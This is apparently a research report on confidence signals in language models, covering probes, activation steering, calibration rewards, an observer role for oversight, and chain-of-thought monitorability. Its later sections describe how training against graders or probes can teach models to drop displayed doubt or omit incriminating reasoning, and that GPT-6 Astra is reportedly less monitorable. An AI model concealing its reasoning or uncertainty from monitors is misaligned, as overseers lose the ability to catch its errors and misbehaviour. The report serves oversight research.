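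Each probe's weights define a direction in the space of hidden states. Cosine similarity is 1 when two directions are the same and 0 when they are at right angles. For the two probes, it stayed below 0.04 at every layer. Miao and Ungar conclude that the model represents its accuracy and its stated confidence separately, and that poor stated confidence is "a readout failure, not a knowledge deficit".

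The low cosine is weak evidence for this. The cosine between two random directions in a $d$-dimensional space has a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{d}$. Qwen2.5-7B's hidden states have 3,584 dimensions, so the standard deviation is about 0.017. A cosine below 0.04 is therefore close to what two random directions would produce, and doesn't suggest that any special arrangement keeps the two signals apart.

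Probes can also point in different directions while reading the same information. Suppose two numbers in the hidden state are always equal. One probe uses the first, with weights (1, 0), and another uses the second, with weights (0, 1). Their cosine is 0, but their outputs are identical. This is more likely here because the probes' training data came from different prompts. One prompt told the model to solve the problem, and the other told it to rate its confidence without solving it, so the numbers that were easiest to use may have differed.

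Miao and Ungar's appendix has a better test. In matched hidden states, they found ten directions that predict accuracy and ten that predict stated confidence. The average angle between the two sets was 76.0° to 79.6°, depending on the layer, compared with 79.1° for random sets. Removing the ten accuracy directions from the hidden states destroyed the prediction of accuracy, but the prediction of stated confidence kept 96% to 99% of its explained variance. If the model had based its stated confidence mainly on the information that predicts accuracy, that explained variance should have fallen much more.

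So this model's stated confidence seems to depend mostly on something other than the accuracy signal. This is roughly what one would expect, since the ratings track accuracy badly, but it doesn't show whether the model could have used the signal. The accuracy probe was trained on questions with graded answers, and it read the hidden state before the model began to answer. It may therefore have learned which kinds of question the model tends to get wrong, even if the model itself has no such estimate to report.

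Miao and Ungar also claim that having the model solve a problem and rate its confidence together makes the problem worse, which they call reasoning contamination. Here they found the directions differently, by subtracting the average hidden state for low ratings or low accuracy from the average for high ones. The cosine between the two directions was as high as +0.26 when the model only rated its confidence and as low as -0.63 when it did both. But the combined prompt asked for the rating first, and they took the hidden states at the end of the prompt, before the model had written any reasoning. The change must therefore come from the instructions, so the name is misleading. The +0.26 also shows that the similarity between the two directions depends on the method used to find them.

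### Changing the stated number from inside

The stronger result concerns control. For each question, Miao and Ungar subtracted the average hidden state that went with ratings below 25% from the average that went with ratings above 75%. They averaged the differences over many questions to get a vector $v$, and added a multiple of it to the hidden state while the model wrote its rating:

$h_{\text{new}} = h + \alpha v$

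This technique is called activation steering. On mathematics problems, Llama-3.1-8B's average stated confidence was 18.2% at $\alpha = -0.75$, 45.3% without steering and 85.8% at $\alpha = 0.75$. A vector derived from mathematics problems also moved Llama's average on trivia, from 6.0% to 76.5% over the same range of $\alpha$. Qwen2.5-7B's average on trivia changed much less, from 52.7% to 64.3%.

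Anyone who runs the model can therefore raise or lower its stated confidence directly, and a supervisor who sees only text can't tell. If the model gives its rating in a separate pass, as in these tests, changing the rating doesn't change the answers.

Miao and Ungar used steering to improve calibration. Their system takes the accuracy probe's estimate, calculates how much steering would make the model state it, and applies that amount. The figures below are expected calibration error (ECE) on mathematics problems.

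| Base model | Stated confidence | After steering |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.149 | 0.037 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.351 | 0.033 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.360 | 0.107 |

They describe the improvement as four- to sevenfold, although their figures range from about threefold to elevenfold. The steered numbers are averages over 50 ratings per question, which would take a lot of computation in normal use. More importantly, all the new information comes from the probe, so someone who can run the probe could show its output directly to the supervisor. Steering might still suit a provider that wants the estimate to appear in the model's text.

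### Why a calibration reward works

A developer can also train a model to state more accurate confidence levels. In reinforcement learning, the model tries many answers, and training makes the highly rewarded ones more likely. For questions with checkable answers, the reward is usually 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, whatever confidence the model states, so always claiming 100% doesn't lower its reward.

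Damani and colleagues subtract a penalty for the gap between the stated confidence $q$ and the outcome. They call the method RLCR, for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. A right answer earns $1 - (1-q)^2$ and a wrong one earns $-q^2$. If the answer has a probability $p$ of being right, the expected reward is

$\mathbb{E}[R] = p - \left[\,p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2\,\right]$

The expression in brackets equals $p - 2pq + q^2$, so

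$\mathbb{E}[R] = 2pq - q^2 = p^2 - (q-p)^2$

The last term is zero when $q = p$ and lowers the reward otherwise, so stating the true probability maximizes the average reward. If an answer has a 70% chance of being right, the average reward is 0.40 for stating 100%, 0.45 for stating 50%, and 0.49 for stating 70%.

At the best $q$, the reward is $p^2$, which grows with $p$, so the model also gains by choosing the answer most likely to be right. Without the reward for correctness, the 70% answer would score at best $-p(1-p)$, or -0.21, while a deliberately wrong answer with a stated confidence of 0% would score 0, the highest possible score. A model could then learn to give nonsense answers and state 0% confidence in them.

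The squared penalty works because it never exceeds 1, the reward for a right answer. Logarithmic loss, another common penalty, has no such limit. With that penalty, the expected reward at $q = p$ is

$p + p\ln p + (1-p)\ln(1-p)$

At $p = 0.5$ this is -0.19, so the deliberately wrong answer, which still gets 0, scores higher. The same is true for every answer with less than about a 65% chance of being right.

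The proof shows where the reward is highest, but training may not reach that point. A model that can't tell easy questions from hard ones does best by stating its average accuracy every time. Suppose half the questions have $p = 0.9$ and half have $p = 0.3$. Stating 0.6 every time earns an average reward of 0.36, while stating the right probability for each question earns 0.45. The extra 0.09 is the variance of $p$ and the only incentive to rank answers correctly. That may be why the squared penalty used by Wang, Luo and colleagues improved calibration but not AUROC.

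### What the reward achieved

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from several paragraphs. They had removed some of the relevant paragraphs, so many questions were hard to answer from the text. They then tested the model on HotpotQA and six other datasets covering trivia, science, mathematics and common sense.

| Confidence from | ECE, HotpotQA | AUROC, HotpotQA | ECE, other datasets | AUROC, other datasets |
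|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness reward, stated number | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Same model, answer's token probabilities | 0.36 | 0.72 | 0.42 | 0.60 |
| Same model, separate trained classifier | 0.07 | 0.66 | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| RLCR, stated number | 0.03 | 0.69 | 0.21 | 0.68 |

Accuracy on HotpotQA was 62.1% with RLCR and 63.0% with the correctness reward. The RLCR model's stated confidence was useful for both purposes, while that of the model trained with the correctness reward was useless for ranking. On the other datasets, RLCR's ECE of 0.21 is still high, and a supervisor should expect to correct the stated confidence using marked answers from their own task. Token probabilities ranked the HotpotQA answers slightly better than RLCR's stated confidence did, so a supervisor who has them and can rescale them would gain less from RLCR.

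When Damani and colleagues trained on mathematics instead, RLCR's stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.67, below the separate classifier's 0.78. A version of RLCR that first learned from 500 written examples of uncertainty analysis matched the classifier, but its accuracy on other subjects was 43.8%, compared with 50.9% for plain RLCR.

Most of the calibration gain came from the reward. When the HotpotQA model skipped its written discussion of uncertainty, its ECE rose from 0.03 to 0.09, but the other model's ECE was 0.34 even with such a discussion. Skipping the discussion also shortened the HotpotQA model's output from 249 tokens to 113.

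Damani and colleagues also used a check that doesn't need marked answers, so any supervisor who can sample several answers can run it. If a question has only one right answer, the confidences a model gives to different answers shouldn't add up to more than 100%. A model that reports 80% confidence in Canberra in one sample and 70% in Sydney in another is therefore inconsistent. RLCR's totals were close to 100% on HotpotQA but exceeded 100% on unfamiliar datasets.

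### Separating the two rewards

Under RLCR, a single reward influences both the answer and the stated confidence. Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* that the goals of accuracy and calibration conflict. They prove that if a model is overconfident, but more confident when right than when wrong, an update that increases accuracy also increases calibration error, and one that reduces calibration error also reduces accuracy. Their method, DCPO (decoupled calibration policy optimization), has the model write its answer first and its confidence afterwards. It rewards the answer's tokens for correctness and the confidence tokens for calibration.

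DCPO also changes the target for the stated confidence. Training already samples eight attempts at each problem, and DCPO sets the target for each attempt halfway between the group's accuracy and that attempt's own result. If six of the eight are right, the target is 0.875 for a right attempt and 0.375 for a wrong one. The group's accuracy is a steadier signal than a single result, but the attempt's own result is still needed to train the model to distinguish right attempts from wrong ones.

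These are averages for Qwen3-8B, without its long reasoning mode, on five sets of mathematics problems.

| Training | Accuracy | ECE of stated confidence |
|---|---|---|
| None of these | 46.4% | 0.435 |
| Correctness reward | 57.4% | 0.372 |
| RLCR | 56.5% | 0.139 |
| DCPO | 60.8% | 0.128 |

How much accuracy RLCR loses depends on the comparison. The model trained for correctness reached 60.4% when it wasn't asked for a confidence and 57.4% when it was, so asking lowered accuracy by 3 points, and RLCR lowered it by less than 1 point more. Ma and colleagues emphasise a larger drop on AIME24, from 40.0% to 32.8%, but that set has only 30 problems. On two of the three programming benchmarks, RLCR was 3 to 5 points less accurate than training with the correctness reward, while DCPO was within 1 point of it.

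DCPO's ECE is only slightly lower than RLCR's. Its advantage in ranking is larger, with an AUROC of 0.861 against 0.782 on MATH-500 and 0.914 against 0.823 on AIME24. When Ma and colleagues removed the separation between the two rewards, ECE doubled to 0.258 and accuracy fell to 57.3%.

Ma and colleagues prove that DCPO leads to calibrated confidence if the penalty is a strictly proper scoring rule, meaning one that is lowest on average only at the true probability. But the penalty they use, the absolute difference between confidence and target, is not strictly proper. Suppose the model gets a problem right 70% of the time and can't tell which attempts succeeded. With a large group, the target is 0.85 for right attempts and 0.35 for wrong ones. The average target is 0.70, and a squared penalty would be lowest there. The absolute penalty is lowest at the median, 0.85, where it averages 0.15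 instead of 0.21. For a problem with a 30% success rate, it is lowest at 0.15. The reward therefore favours confidence that is too high on problems the model usually gets right and too low on those it usually gets wrong, so the good results must depend partly on how the model learns in practice.

The separation is also incomplete. *Shared Experience, Separate Learning* (2026) points out that the two rewards apply to different tokens but change the same model weights, so training on confidence can affect the answers.

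### Training for faithfulness

Developers can also train a model to report its internal signal without using an answer key, but the reported confidence can be no better than the signal. Zhang, Mayowa and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Confidence Alignment*, replaced the stated percentage in each multiple-choice answer with the token probability of the chosen option. They then trained the model to prefer the edited version to the original. The table gives averages over four datasets.

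| Model | Correlation before and after | Average gap in points before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.34, 0.42 | 9.9, 5.0 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.19, 0.13 | 23.0, 48.9 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.28, 0.23 | 38.7, 44.0 |

The method helped Gemma but made the other two models less faithful. Gemma's improvement is doubtful because its stated and internal confidences were nearly all between 90% and 100% before training, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that training may only have pushed more of its statements into that range.

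Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*, measure the internal signal by agreement between repeated answers. Metacognition means monitoring one's own thinking, and their method, RLMF, rewards a form of it. The model writes a confidence after every sentence. Training compares these confidences with the agreement between samples and computes $F_{\text{gold}}$, the share of sentences where the two are close. The model also predicts this share, giving $F_{\text{pred}}$. The accuracy of the prediction is

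$Z = 1 - (F_{\text{pred}} - F_{\text{gold}})^2$

If a response is more faithful than the average for its group, training multiplies the faithfulness part of its learning signal by $1 + Z$. Suppose seven of ten sentences have faithful confidences. Predicting that share as 0.9 gives $Z = 0.96$ and a multiplier of 1.96, while a poor prediction of 0.2 still gives 1.75, so predicting well only modestly changes how good responses rank. Other parts of the reward cover correct answers, ordinary calibration and the required format.

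A separate language model then rewrites the text, turning the numbers into hedging words suited to the reader. The developer can change the style of hedging without repeating the training, but the words that reach the supervisor no longer come directly from the model whose confidence they describe. Liu and colleagues report better faithfulness than earlier methods on ten tasks, with no loss of accuracy, and gains of up to 63% over standard reinforcement learning. People comparing the hedged texts preferred them to the strongest alternative 96% of the time on average, but this preference concerns the quality of the wording and is no evidence that the confidence was right.

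### A preregistered failure

Before measuring anything, Cacioli published a plan for improving the stated confidence of Gemma 3 4B, including the result that would count as failure. The model answered each of 2,000 trivia questions ten times. Cacioli converted the number of correct answers into a target confidence, from 5% for none to 95% for all ten, and trained the model to give its most common answer with that confidence. To avoid teaching the model falsehoods, the plan included only questions where the most common answer was right.

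Training lowered the AUROC of stated confidence from 0.554 to 0.509 and reduced accuracy by 7.6 percentage points. The filter caused this by removing examples with wrong answers. The model got 48% of the questions right every time and 36% wrong every time, so almost all the remaining examples had a confidence target of 95%, and the model had no examples of low confidence to learn from.

In an unplanned follow-up, Cacioli repeated the training with all 2,000 questions. AUROC rose to 0.774, higher than token entropy at 0.701. A copy trained on the same answers with shuffled confidence targets scored 0.501, so the gain came from the targets. However, the model now almost always stated its confidence as either 5% or 95%. It was right on 22.3% of the answers it rated at 5% and 77.1% of those it rated at 95%. These ratings are useful as a warning but badly calibrated, with an ECE of about 0.18.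 Accuracy still fell by 7.5 points.

Cacioli presents this as compressing ten answers into one, and compares the AUROC of 0.774 with 0.999 for the ten-answer signal. That signal counts correct answers, so computing it requires the answer key. A supervisor can see only how much the answers agree, which doesn't reveal errors the model makes consistently. The experiment is better understood as training on marked answers, and a supervisor can learn little from the gap between 0.774 and 0.999.

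### A separate role for reports about the model

Some researchers have trained models to admit misbehaviour, as Joglekar and colleagues did in 2025. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight*, a 2026 paper from the research organisation Transluce, objects that these methods each teach a single kind of report, such as an admission of error. A model may also misdescribe its own actions without intending to mislead, and rewarding honesty doesn't give it better knowledge of what it did.

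The Transluce researchers instead gave Qwen3.6-27B a new role, the observer, alongside the usual user and assistant. A supervisor can pause a conversation and ask the observer about the assistant, and the assistant never sees the exchange. The observer and the assistant use the same weights, so the observer can draw on the computation that produced the assistant's reply. Training rewards the observer only for accuracy, so it has no incentive to please the user.

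The researchers built the training questions from the assistant's actual behaviour. In some, the observer saw a prompt and had to predict the reply. In others, it saw a reply and had to work out a hidden instruction behind it, such as "speak like a pirate". Additional training kept the assistant close to its original behaviour.

They then tested whether the observer could detect sycophancy, false answers given under pressure, cheating on programming tasks, false claims, such as claiming to have run code, and estimates influenced by irrelevant values. The observer had not been trained on any of these tasks.

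| Method | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|
| Observer | 0.907 |
| Same training given to the assistant itself | 0.877 |
| General honesty training | 0.864 |
| External model reading the transcript | 0.828 |
| Activation oracle | 0.796 |
| Asking the untrained assistant | 0.776 |
| Two larger models trained on the observer's data | 0.684 and 0.647 |

*Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* takes the last row as evidence that sharing weights with the assistant helps, because the larger models were trained on the same data and did much worse. But they also did worse than an external model with no such training, so the data may have been a poor fit for them. The difference between 0.907 and 0.828 is a more cautious estimate of the observer's advantage. The study covers one model, and the programming test has only 40 cases.

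These scores measure how well the observer detects misbehaviour, and it may not be as good at judging whether an honest answer is right. They also come from the log-probabilities of the observer's possible replies. When the observer reasoned and then stated a probability in text, its AUROC fell to 0.823, about the same as the 0.822 for a larger external model that also reasoned. The Transluce researchers think the main cause is that a written probability is coarser than a log-probability. A supervisor who sees only text would lose most of the benefit, unless the provider returned the log-probabilities or a score computed from them.

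The observer's training may help supervisors who can only question the assistant. After that training, direct questions to the assistant reached an AUROC of 0.892, up from 0.776, although this result also relied on log-probabilities. The researchers don't know why the score rose. The training may have improved the assistant's self-reports or changed its behaviour in ways that are easier to detect.

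The same method could in principle train reports of uncertainty. In one stage, the observer predicts how often the assistant would behave in a certain way after a change to the prompt, and a Brier score compares the prediction with repeated samples. Developers could train faithful confidence by asking the observer how often the assistant would repeat its answer. If they had an answer key, they could also train calibration by asking how often the answer is right. They would have to keep the observer's reports out of the assistant's training. The Transluce researchers warn that using the reports as a reward could teach the assistant to evade the observer.

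## What training does to the signals, and how to check them afterwards

A probe or a confidence threshold that works on one version of a model may fail on the next, because training changes the numbers it depends on. Such a failure has three possible causes, and each needs a different response. Ordinary training can distort the signal as a side effect, even if nobody looks at the signal during training. The reward can depend on the signal, so training changes what the supervisor reads. Or the model can deliberately conceal something, changing its output because a monitor is reading it. There is plenty of evidence for side effects, some for the effect of rewards that depend on the signal, and very little for concealment that nobody asked for.

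### Calibration before and after preference training

A base model learns to predict the next token of existing text, and receives a penalty of $-\log p$ when it gave the actual next token probability $p$. This tends to calibrate its probabilities. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) explain in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that if a model put too much probability on the answers it ranks highest, scaling those probabilities down would reduce the penalty, so training tends to remove the excess. A calibrated model still makes errors, though. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, Kalai and colleagues expect a base model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

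Preference training then makes the model more likely to give answers that people rate highly. In its best-known form, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict their choices, and the language model learns to write answers that the reward model scores highly.

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) contains the best-known early measurement of how post-training affects token probabilities. On part of the MMLU exam, the base model's probabilities for options A to D closely matched how often those options were right. After post-training, which included RLHF, the match was much worse, although the two versions did about equally well on multiple-choice exams. The same training greatly improved GPT-4's score on TruthfulQA, which asks about popular falsehoods, so a model's probabilities can become less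 informative even as its answers become more truthful.

He, Cui and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating Uncertainty Calibration of Aligned Language Models under the Multiple-Choice Setting*, found the same pattern in open models of 7 to 70 billion parameters. Every chat model they tested had a higher ECE than its base model. They also separated a model's uncertainty about the answer from its uncertainty about the format $F$ of its reply:

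$p(y \mid x) = p(y \mid x, F)\; p(F \mid x)$

Suppose a base model has a 0.5 chance of starting its reply with a letter, and picks B 70% of the time when it does. The probability of "B" is then 0.35, which looks underconfident. Showing the model a few solved examples raises the 0.5, the format term, to nearly 1 and leaves the 0.7 unchanged. Ideally, training would do the same, but He et al. found that each stage of training also raised the model's confidence in its answer, whether or not accuracy improved. Anyone comparing a chat model with its base model therefore needs to give the base model some examples first, or the comparison will mix the change in format with the change in confidence.

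*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) compares three versions of Mistral-7B to find which training stage harms calibration. The base model and a version trained only to imitate good replies were fairly well calibrated. A version that then went through direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns from pairs of answers without a separate reward model, was significantly miscalibrated. According to the paper, this is because the first two stages use a penalty that is lowest on average when the model's probabilities match the true ones, while DPO does not.

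Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*, measured the damage in four preference-trained models and tried to repair it. They compared temperature scaling with further training on 3,000 exam questions and their correct answers. Temperature scaling divides all the logits by one number, chosen using marked answers, and flattens the probabilities if that number is above 1. These are the ECE values on held-out questions from the same exams and on a new exam, ARC-Challenge.

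| Model | Unrepaired | Temperature scaling | Further training | Temperature scaling, new exam | Further training, new exam |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-Tulu-8B | 0.195 | 0.113 | 0.024 | 0.068 | 0.069 |
| Vicuna-7B | 0.142 | 0.060 | 0.038 | 0.022 | 0.033 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.156 | 0.067 | 0.054 | 0.116 | 0.023 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.201 | 0.080 | 0.065 | 0.099 | 0.042 |

Further training clearly beat temperature scaling on the original exams and slightly raised accuracy there. On the new exam, temperature scaling, which is much simpler, did as well or better for two of the four models. So a developer can undo most of the damage, at least on multiple-choice questions, the only kind Xiao and colleagues tested.

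They call the damage universal, but they chose these four models for their notably poor calibration. In their tests, Meta's official chat version of Llama-3.1-8B was reasonably well calibrated. The amount of damage depends on how the developer trained the model, so a supervisor has to measure it on the model in use.

### How preference training sharpens probabilities

RLHF usually includes a penalty for moving too far from the model as it was before this stage, called the reference model. Training looks for the model $\pi$ that maximises

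$\mathbb{E}[r(x,y)] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$

Here $r$ is the reward, KL measures how far the new probabilities are from the reference model's, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The solution multiplies each answer's old probability by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales the results to add up to one. Leng, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, use the same relationship in reverse to read a reward from a DPO model's probabilities. For two answers, the rescaling cancels out:

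$\dfrac{\pi(y_1 \mid x)}{\pi(y_2 \mid x)} = \dfrac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1 \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2 \mid x)}\; e^{(r_1 - r_2)/\beta}$

Suppose the reference model gives two answers probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, the reward gap is 1 and $\beta$ is 0.5. The old odds are 1.5, and training multiplies them by $e^2$, or 7.4. The new odds are about 11, so the probabilities become 0.92 and 0.08, even though the model has learned nothing new about the question.

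Moving probability towards the answer that the reward model scores highest would be an improvement if that answer were always right. But suppose the reward model gives the highest score to whichever answer sounds most familiar, and this is always the answer that the language model already gave the highest probability. On 100 such questions, 60 of these answers are right both before and after training. Training raises the language model's confidence in them from 0.60 to 0.92, so a signal that was perfectly calibrated now has a calibration error of 0.32.

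The result depends heavily on $\beta$. In the usual model of preference data, a reward gap of 1 means that people prefer the first answer about 73% of the time. If the two answers start out equally likely, training with $\beta = 1$ gives the first a probability of 0.73, which matches people's preferences. Training with $\beta = 0.5$ gives it 0.88, which overshoots them. Xiao and colleagues call this kind of overshoot preference collapse, and suggest that it carries over from preferences between texts to the choice between A, B, C and D.

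Whether a supervisor can correct the distortion depends on how much the reward gap varies between questions. If the gap is the same for every question, the order of the answers doesn't change, and Platt scaling can restore the old probabilities. Suppose instead that one answer starts at 0.8 with no reward gap, and another starts at 0.6 with a gap of 1. The first stays at 0.8 while the second rises to 0.92. The answer that was less likely to be correct now has the higher confidence, and rescaling can't reverse that order.

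### Reward models that favour confident wording

Leng and colleagues tested whether reward models prefer confident answers. They used pairs of answers in which one was better, and added a line giving a confidence score on a scale from 0 to 10. They chose the score at random from 7 to 10 for high confidence and from 0 to 3 for low confidence. The figures are for ArmoRM, a reward model, and Tulu-2-DPO-7B, a language model used as a reward model.

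| Comparison | ArmoRM | Tulu-2-DPO-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Better answer beats worse, no confidence given | 92% | 75% |
| Better answer with low confidence beats worse with high | 41% | 64% |
| High confidence beats low on the same better answer | 97% | 60% |
| High confidence beats low on the same worse answer | 87% | 59% |

The 97% comes from 2,884 preferences for high confidence against 89 for low. Preferring high confidence on good answers is reasonable, so the last row is better evidence of bias. ArmoRM gave worse answers a higher score for claiming more confidence, so strongly that a line of random numbers usually outweighed the quality of the answer. The bias was much weaker in the Tulu model.

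Leng and colleagues' results are mixed on whether training with such a reward model makes stated confidence worse, though one would expect it to and they say it did. They compared Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B before and after standard preference training, on six datasets, with and without written reasoning. ECE rose in 11 of the 24 comparisons and fell in 13.

This may be because stated confidence was already near its maximum. When Llama reasoned through GSM8K problems, training raised its accuracy from 54.8% to 73.9%, and its ECE fell from 0.437 to 0.257. If the model was overconfident at every confidence level, adding accuracy and ECE gives its average stated confidence, which was about 0.985 before training and 0.996 after. ECE fell because the model got more answers right while its stated confidence barely changed. A supervisor who saw only the fall in ECE might think the model had become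 better at judging its own answers.

They also tried two remedies. One retrains the reward model to prefer high confidence on better answers and low confidence on worse ones. The other leaves the reward model alone and adjusts its score:

$r = \hat{r} + 2(\hat{r} - \bar{r})(s - 0.5)$

Here $\hat{r}$ is the score of the answer without its confidence line, $\bar{r}$ is a running average of such scores, and $s$ is the stated confidence between 0 and 1. With an average of 0 and a stated confidence of 0.9, a score of 1 rises to 1.8 and a score of -1 falls to -1.8. Training with this adjustment gave a lower ECE than standard preference training in all 24 comparisons. But the AUROC of stated confidence remained between 0.49 and 0.70, so stated confidence was still of little use for choosing which answers to check.

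Models still often state wrong answers without any sign of doubt. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), they hedged in 24.7% of wrong answers and 11.1% of right ones, so hedging was only a weak sign of error (AUROC 0.56). When a question left out information needed to answer it, such as which person it was about, models that answered anyway first mentioned the gap or stated their assumption in only 5.7% of cases. The paper tested models after training and didn't compare them with their base models, so these figures don't show how much of the problem comes from preference training.

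### Tests that give no credit for "I don't know"

Developers also compare models by their scores on public tests, and most of these tests give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else. Kalai and colleagues checked ten popular tests and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, might give some, but under its marking scheme such a reply could score lower than an answer with invented details.

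Suppose two models take a 100-question test. Each knows 60 of the answers and has a 10% chance of guessing each of the other 40 correctly. The model that declines to answer those 40 scores 60. The model that guesses ranks higher, with an average score of 64, but it also gives an average of 36 wrong answers that its supervisor has to catch.

Kalai and colleagues propose a penalty for wrong answers, together with an instruction that tells the model how sure it should be before it answers. For a threshold $t$, a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer loses $t/(1-t)$ points. If an answer has a probability $p$ of being right, its expected score is

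$p - (1-p)\dfrac{t}{1-t}$

This is positive exactly when $p$ is greater than $t$. The penalty is 1 for a threshold of 0.5, 3 for 0.75, and 9 for 0.9. The paper prints 2 for 0.75, but a penalty of 2 corresponds to a threshold of two-thirds. With a penalty of 3, the model that declines still scores 60, while the one that guesses falls to $64 - 3 \times 36 = -44$.

Other researchers had penalized wrong answers, usually without telling the model. Kalai and colleagues argue that the instructions should include the confidence threshold for answering. If the penalty is hidden, no single model can be best, because a high penalty favors models that decline more often and a low one favors models that guess more. With a stated threshold, the same model can score best at every level by adjusting when it declines. They also want the penalties added to the main benchmarks, since a separate hallucination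 test does little good if all the prominent tests reward guessing.

The arithmetic is sound, but Kalai and colleagues don't measure how much these tests contribute to overconfidence. A benchmark affects a model only through its developer's decisions, such as which version to release. Training on checkable questions creates a more direct incentive when it uses the same 1-or-0 scoring. The penalty also shows the supervisor only whether the model's confidence passed the threshold on each question, so it can't replace a calibrated number.

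### When the reward depends on the signal

Scoring of this kind doesn't reward a model for showing doubt, but some other rewards penalise it for doing so. For example, a developer might penalise hedging because customers dislike it, or try to reduce hallucinations by rewarding low scores on an uncertainty detector.

Suppose a model is right 60% of the time and calibrated, so it displays an uncertainty of 0.40. Its reward is its accuracy minus half of the uncertainty it displays:

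$R = \text{accuracy} - 0.5 \times \text{displayed uncertainty}$

| What the model does | Accuracy | Displayed uncertainty | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Displays its uncertainty honestly | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Improves its answers and displays its uncertainty honestly | 0.65 | 0.35 | 0.475 |
| Displays no doubt | 0.60 | 0 | 0.60 |

Improving accuracy by five points gains 0.075, while removing the display gains 0.20. To reach 0.60 with an honest display, the model would have to be right 73% of the time. Changing the display is much easier than becoming more accurate, so training is likely to change the display first. The developer would then see the displayed uncertainty fall to zero and might conclude that the hallucinations had gone, even though the model made as many errors as before.

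Training reinforces whatever raised the reward, so this can happen without any intent to mislead. Calibration rewards such as RLCR avoid the problem by comparing stated confidence with the outcome.

The experiments by Leng and colleagues include a case of this. In one version of their training, a quarter of the single-turn prompts asked for a stated confidence, and the uncorrected reward model scored the whole reply, including the number. For Llama-3-8B, ECE was higher than after standard training in 9 of 12 comparisons. On science questions that the model answered directly, the AUROC of its stated confidence fell from 0.651 to 0.505, so that number was almost useless for finding errors. For Mistral-7B, ECE was higher in only 6 of 12. The effect is therefore real in Llama but doubtful in Mistral, which is weaker evidence than one might expect from the arithmetic.

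The same incentive can affect internal signals. If the reward falls whenever a probe detects uncertainty, training can lower the probe's score by making answers more reliable or by changing the hidden states so that the probe no longer detects unreliable answers. Leaving the probe's output out of the reward removes that incentive.

### Keeping the chain of thought from graders

A reasoning model's chain of thought is the most valuable text a supervisor can read beyond the answer itself. It may contain a doubt that the answer omits, or a plan to cheat on a test. In this report, a grader is a language model that reads a transcript and scores it for training. When the transcript includes the chain of thought, the chain affects the reward. If the grader lowers the score of a chain that mentions cheating, the model can get a higher reward by not cheating or by not mentioning it.

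OpenAI has a policy against directly grading chains of thought while training reasoning models, because it found earlier that grading can teach a model to leave out incriminating thoughts and still misbehave. *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL*, which OpenAI published in May 2026, reports that the company had done so by accident. Using a new automated system, OpenAI found that graders had seen chains of thought in some training runs for GPT-5.4 Thinking, several Instant models from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.4, and two smaller models. It found no clear loss of monitorability, meaning how well a monitor can detect misbehaviour from the chain of thought, but couldn't rule out effects that are harder to measure.

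The research organisation Redwood Research mostly agreed with this analysis in *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*. The finding is good news about these runs, but it is weak evidence about the effects of stronger training pressure on the chain of thought. OpenAI itself expects monitorability to decline if that pressure is strong enough.

Anthropic made similar mistakes. According to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, a technical error exposed about 8% of chains of thought to the reward function during the training of Claude Mythos. The same error affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 and went unnoticed for a long time. A different error had already exposed a smaller number of chains near the end of Opus 4.6's training, and Redwood argues that Anthropic should have changed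 its development process after discovering it. Two leading developers meant to keep a signal out of training and failed, which is a good reason to verify the separation automatically in every run.

### Reduced monitorability in GPT-6 Astra

When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, the company's *Safety overview* (2026) warned that the model is less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra is less likely to include incriminating information in its chain of thought and better able to control what the chain contains. The full system card, as quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, describes the decrease in monitorability as substantial and reports it at most output lengths.

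Controllability here means how well a model can follow instructions about its own chain of thought. OpenAI's March 2026 paper, *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good*, treated low controllability as reassuring because a model that can't control its chain can't easily use it to mislead a monitor. Forkast reports that controllability rose from 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 60.9% for Astra, which largely removes that reassurance.

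The cause of the change is unclear. The overview doesn't give one, and nothing in it shows that graders had seen Astra's chains of thought. Another possible cause is the model's architecture. Astra uses a looped transformer, which runs a token through the same layers repeatedly, so the model can do more work in its hidden states before it writes anything. Forkast blames this design for making the reasoning harder to read, but the experts who spoke to Fortune (2026) did not necessarily think it had made Astra harder to monitor. They worried mainly that other companies would copy the design and take it further until nobody could read a model's reasoning. A third possibility is that a more capable model needs to write down less to complete the same task.

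OpenAI's tests measure evidence of misbehaviour, so they don't show whether Astra's chain of thought has also become a worse guide to its uncertainty. A model might leave out its reasons for breaking a rule but still write that it isn't sure of a date. A supervisor who uses the chain of thought to find doubtful answers would need to test separately how well it shows the model's uncertainty.

### Deliberate concealment

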